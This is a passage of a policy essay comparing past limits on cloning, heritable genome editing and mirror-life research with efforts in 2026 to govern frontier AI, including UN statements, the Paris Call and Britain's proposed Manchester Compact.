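None of these won over the Americans, whose officials preferred no treaty to a partial one. By the autumn of 2003 the United States and Costa Rica led more than forty countries backing the total ban, while Belgium and Britain led a smaller group backing the narrow one. On 6 November Iran, acting for the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the whole subject for two years. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003), the UN's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone, with 15 countries abstaining and 17 absent. In December the General Assembly shortened the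 delay to one year.

One changed vote would have kept the talks going, but it would probably not have produced an effective treaty. The United States was pressing for a vote on the total ban, and countries that allowed research cloning were unlikely to join it.

In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It asked countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The declaration is not binding, and Britain, Belgium and China, which voted against it, continued to allow research cloning.

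Even so, nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. In 2002, three people claimed that they had done it or were about to, but none produced a clone. Dozens of countries have banned reproductive cloning in their own laws, though the United States has no federal ban. Isasi and Annas suggested in 2003 that a ban might hold in practice without a treaty. Several governments had said they would welcome research cloning, but none had offered a haven for reproductive cloning. Few people would want a child genetically identical to themselves, so there was little to gain from defying everybody else.

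They also thought that cloning a person might be impossible, which makes the success harder to interpret. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly. They transferred 79 embryos made from foetal cells to 21 females and got two healthy infants. When they used cells from adult monkeys, two infants were born and both soon died. A doctor who tried this with people would need many women willing to go through failed pregnancies, and would probably find it hard to keep the attempt secret.

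Where there is more demand, researchers do move abroad to avoid a rule, which Isasi and Annas call regulatory arbitrage. The American fertility specialist Jamie Grifo collaborated on an experiment in China that the rules at home prevented. The team moved the nuclei of a patient's embryos into another woman's eggs and started a triplet pregnancy, but none of the foetuses survived. China outlawed the technique in 2003, around the time the experiment became public. In 2016 the study's lead author, John Zhang, announced the birth of a boy conceived by a related method. His team had transferred that embryo in Mexico. By then Britain had legalised such treatment, under licence, for women who would otherwise pass on certain severe diseases.

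### Heritable genome editing

Europe's ban on heritable editing binds the countries that joined it. The Council of Europe opened its Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, known as the Oviedo Convention, for signature in 1997. It allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and forbids any that aim to alter the genome of descendants. By 2020, 29 countries had ratified it and more than 50 had laws or regulations against heritable editing, according to *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Andorno, Baylis and colleagues, 2020). Britain and Germany never signed the convention but have strict laws of their own. China and the United States are also outside it.

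In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. *Regulating Genome Editing Under International Human Rights Law* (Yotova, 2020) reports that he recruited seven couples in which the father had HIV and tried to make their children resistant to the virus. Doctors already had other ways to protect the children from infection, so there was no real need for the editing. He failed to reproduce the protective mutation and instead created a new one with unknown effects. China's ethical guidelines prohibited the experiment but were not binding.

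Scientists almost everywhere condemned He. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and revealed that a third child had been born. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. In Russia, the biologist Denis Rebrikov reported in 2019 that he had edited human eggs to prevent deafness and planned to use the technique to start a pregnancy, but he has not announced one.

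He Jiankui's experiment exposed the weakness of a ban that begins at pregnancy, like the one in the species treaty. The authorities found out after the twins were born, when the law could only punish him. Several American scientists had known of his plans, but none had raised the alarm publicly.

The affair produced many proposals for a moratorium. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including two pioneers of the CRISPR editing method, called in *Nature* for a worldwide halt to clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, any country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted others and had broad support at home. A World Health Organization (WHO) advisory committee wrote that it would be irresponsible for anyone to proceed yet, and asked for a public registry of all research on editing human genomes. Other scientists thought a treaty would be too rigid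 and preferred a voluntary halt, according to Yotova. No treaty followed, and Yotova found that governments themselves had done very little.

In May 2025 three international bodies that represent gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They had a commercial reason as well as an ethical one. Their members edit the cells of living patients, and a scandal over edited babies could turn the public and regulators against that work too.

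By 2026 the main practical argument for waiting had weakened. Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University edited early human embryos with a newer, more precise method, without the major chromosome damage that earlier methods often caused. Jamie Metzl, a writer on technology who served on the WHO committee, thinks much work remains before anyone could use the method in a clinic, but he expects the remaining obstacles to be less and less technical. He complains that far too little has come of the committee's recommendations.

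In a Le Monde article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Lucas Harrington, who runs the start-up Preventive, says that editing embryos to prevent disease could become one of the century's most important health technologies if it proves safe. Annas and his colleagues foresaw that condition and looked for an argument that would still hold if the dangers were gone.

In the United States, the chief obstacle for a company that wants to start pregnancies with genetically modified embryos is a clause that Congress first put into a spending law in December 2015. It stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to do so. Because a clinical trial needs the agency's permission, the clause is in effect a ban, though it creates no new crime. It lapses unless Congress renews it with each year's budget, so a company that wants to end the ban only has to persuade Congress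 to leave it out.

The economist Daron Acemoglu is fairly optimistic. He argues in The Manila Times that embryo editing will be easier to govern than AI because respected scientific academies and regulators already have guidelines for it, and most scientists accept them. He would ban private purchases of such treatment and offer whatever proves safe to everyone. The record partly supports his optimism. Many laboratories know how to edit an embryo, but only one scientist is known to have used the method to produce children. However, doing so was dangerous and brought scientists little reward. If the method becomes safe and parents are willing to pay, scientists will be much more tempted to use it.

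### Mirror life

Scientists called for a limit on mirror-life research before anyone could create a mirror organism. Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things use only one form of the most important ones, with right-handed DNA and left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and most antibiotics would probably not work against it.

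In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. They asked colleagues not to create mirror organisms, which they thought were at least ten years away. Some of them were giving up their own ambitions, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been one of four lead researchers on a large government grant to work towards a mirror cell.

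The response to mirror life has been quick compared with the responses to cloning and embryo editing. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* lists the main steps. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to develop rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium. In July the United States prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Scientists have also met in Manchester, Paris and Singapore to discuss what to do next.

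Wain-Hobson (2026) notes with approval in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the American rule is one footnote in a wider policy against research that could make microbes more dangerous. An institution that breaks the rule can lose its funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). These penalties are a much weaker deterrent for a company that takes no government money.

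Limits on funding also change from one government to the next. The same policy bans experiments like the ones in 2011 in which two teams altered bird flu so that it spread between ferrets. Flu researchers paused such work for about a year after an outcry. The American government stopped funding some of it in 2014, resumed funding it in 2017 with extra review, and has now prohibited it.

The mirror-life moratorium has held so far, but nobody can yet make a mirror organism, so it is too early to count this as a success, as Mint does. Scientists have also not agreed on where research should stop. Mirror molecules are useful because the body breaks them down slowly, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one mirror-image amino acid. But the techniques for making these molecules are also steps towards a mirror cell. The first serious test of the moratorium will come when a laboratory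 wants to take a profitable step that also brings a mirror organism closer.

The ten-year forecast may be too long. Earlier in 2026, researchers at Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell from non-living chemicals that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. This shows that scientists are learning to put the parts together, though the cell is not a mirror cell and is not properly alive. Dario Amodei has warned that a sufficiently powerful AI could shorten the wait considerably.

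The policy institute RAND argues that regulators cannot wait to deal with the harms of mirror life as they appear, because the first successful experiment might be the last chance to contain it. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) concludes that prevention is the only reliable defence. Homeland Security Newswire's summary of the strategy, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, adds that there would be few dependable warning signs, and that some scientists may go ahead because they doubt the danger or believe they can control it. RAND wants the United States to seek an agreement with China first, because an agreement among allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to avoid.

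The case against making mirror bacteria is very close to the case for halting superintelligence, and it has the same main weakness. Some of the gravest claims about mirror bacteria, such as that they would spread unchecked, can't be confirmed without making the bacteria. Biologists accepted the limit anyway, probably because mirror molecules can serve almost every purpose a mirror organism could.

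### What the cases have in common

Limits seem to have held better when few laboratories could do the work, outsiders could see violations, researchers gave up little profit by complying, and scientists agreed with the limits. The table shows how far each case met these conditions, with frontier AI for comparison.

| Research | Capable laboratories | Visibility of the forbidden act | Profit given up | Agreement among scientists | Result |
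|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Dozens | Low until publication | Little at first | Strong, for a short halt | No known breach, then gradual loosening |
| Reproductive cloning | Few | High once a child is born | Little | Nearly complete | No proven breach |
| Heritable editing | Many | High once a child is born | Little so far, but growing | Strong against use now, divided about later | One known breach |
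| Mirror life | None yet | Low in the early stages | Little | Strong, except on where to stop | Not yet tested |
| Frontier AI | A few companies | High for large training runs, low for self-improvement | Enormous | Divided | Companies ignored the 2023 call for a pause |

Four cases are too few to show which feature matters most, and agreement is also more likely when a technology has few laboratories and no market. Still, heritable editing suggests that a small number of laboratories is not essential. Visibility may not be essential either, since the 1974 halt depended almost entirely on trust. None of the limits has yet faced both large profits and serious disagreement among scientists, and AI presents both.

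A column in Mint reaches a similar conclusion from the mirror life moratorium alone. The column names five conditions for that moratorium's success: scientists agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no commercial money had been invested, the research community was small, no government had staked its position on winning, and the pioneers were willing to stop. According to the column, AI meets none of these conditions.

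That is too harsh on one point, because although the AI research community is large, a limit would have to bind only the few companies at the frontier, at least until their rivals caught up. It is also partly out of date, because the pioneers have changed their views, and several heads of the leading laboratories now support a slowdown, though not a halt.

Large training runs are fairly easy to detect, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a model in a data centre is redesigning its successor or doing ordinary paid work, since both use the same machines. An edited embryo eventually becomes a child, whose existence is evidence of the editing, but the only visible result of a company letting an AI improve itself might be a better model, which would be hard to distinguish from its regular releases every few months.

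The biggest difference between AI and the biological cases is profit. Biologists could give up the mirror bacterium and keep the medicines, but AI companies sell the same general abilities that people fear. Mint notes that a broad pause would also slow biology and the other sciences that now rely on AI. Limiting only fully automated AI research would cost companies less, because they could keep selling their existing models. But they expect that research to give them their next advantage, so even this narrow limit would require them to give up far more than Berg's colleagues did.

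Scientists disagree about the central danger of AI, whereas nearly everyone at the UN opposed cloning babies. The cloning talks failed because some countries wanted to keep allowing the cloning of embryos for research. A proposal on AI limited to what most people agree on would have a better chance of being adopted, and in 2026 several governments tried to find one.

### How far governments went in 2026

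On 21 September, as leaders gathered at the United Nations, Finland and Norway led a joint statement that AI must stay under human direction and control. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators. It asks governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help verify compliance and call states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds, but it does not mention a pause.

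Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, counts 22 countries behind the statement, but two of the 22 signatures came from Finland and one from the European Commission, so only 20 countries signed. They include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories, although President Macron called for stronger controls that week, as did the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who wanted "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

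The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain as signatories. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut systems down when things go wrong. The last promise goes further than anything in the September statement, and the companies that made it could carry it out. But Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

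The Paris Call is voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to its content but doubted it would work unless regulators followed it up. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quotes him on earlier voluntary promises: "it hasn't worked before".

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Only governments can adopt such a framework. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) adds that he did not want a single model for every country, and spoke instead of comparable assessments, common terms and help for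 countries that cannot yet test AI themselves.

Britain's plan has a similar timetable. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors. The government's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the summit.

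The institute had given Burnham reason to hurry. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter in which the institute wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait until the summit to act. At 2026's pace, companies would release several generations of models before anyone signed an agreement.

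The G20 has one advantage over the other forums in that both the United States and China are members. Both can be persuaded to sign something. In 2023 they joined the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit, along with 26 other countries, and promised to work towards a shared understanding of the risks. But the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reported that the summit did not aim to set binding rules. Proposals have since become more specific, and neither of these two countries, which matter most, has joined the September statement or the Paris Call. The Manchester Compact may force a choice between including substantive commitments and getting both countries to sign.

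None of these documents is binding or forbids any research. The binding rules on frontier AI are still national or regional, like the European Union's AI Act, and the bills to ban superintelligence have not passed. Cloning suggests that limits can hold without a treaty, since national bans seem to have been enough. But those bans covered most of the places where someone might have tried it, and no country wanted to be the exception. The leading AI companies are concentrated in the United States and China, so most of the countries that signed in September have few frontier laboratories to restrain.

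Aguirre wants to halt AI that improves itself and to have every country shut out companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A company that earns a large share of its income in Europe would have to take the threat of exclusion seriously. The threat would matter much less to a laboratory that kept its best model to itself and used it to build the next one.
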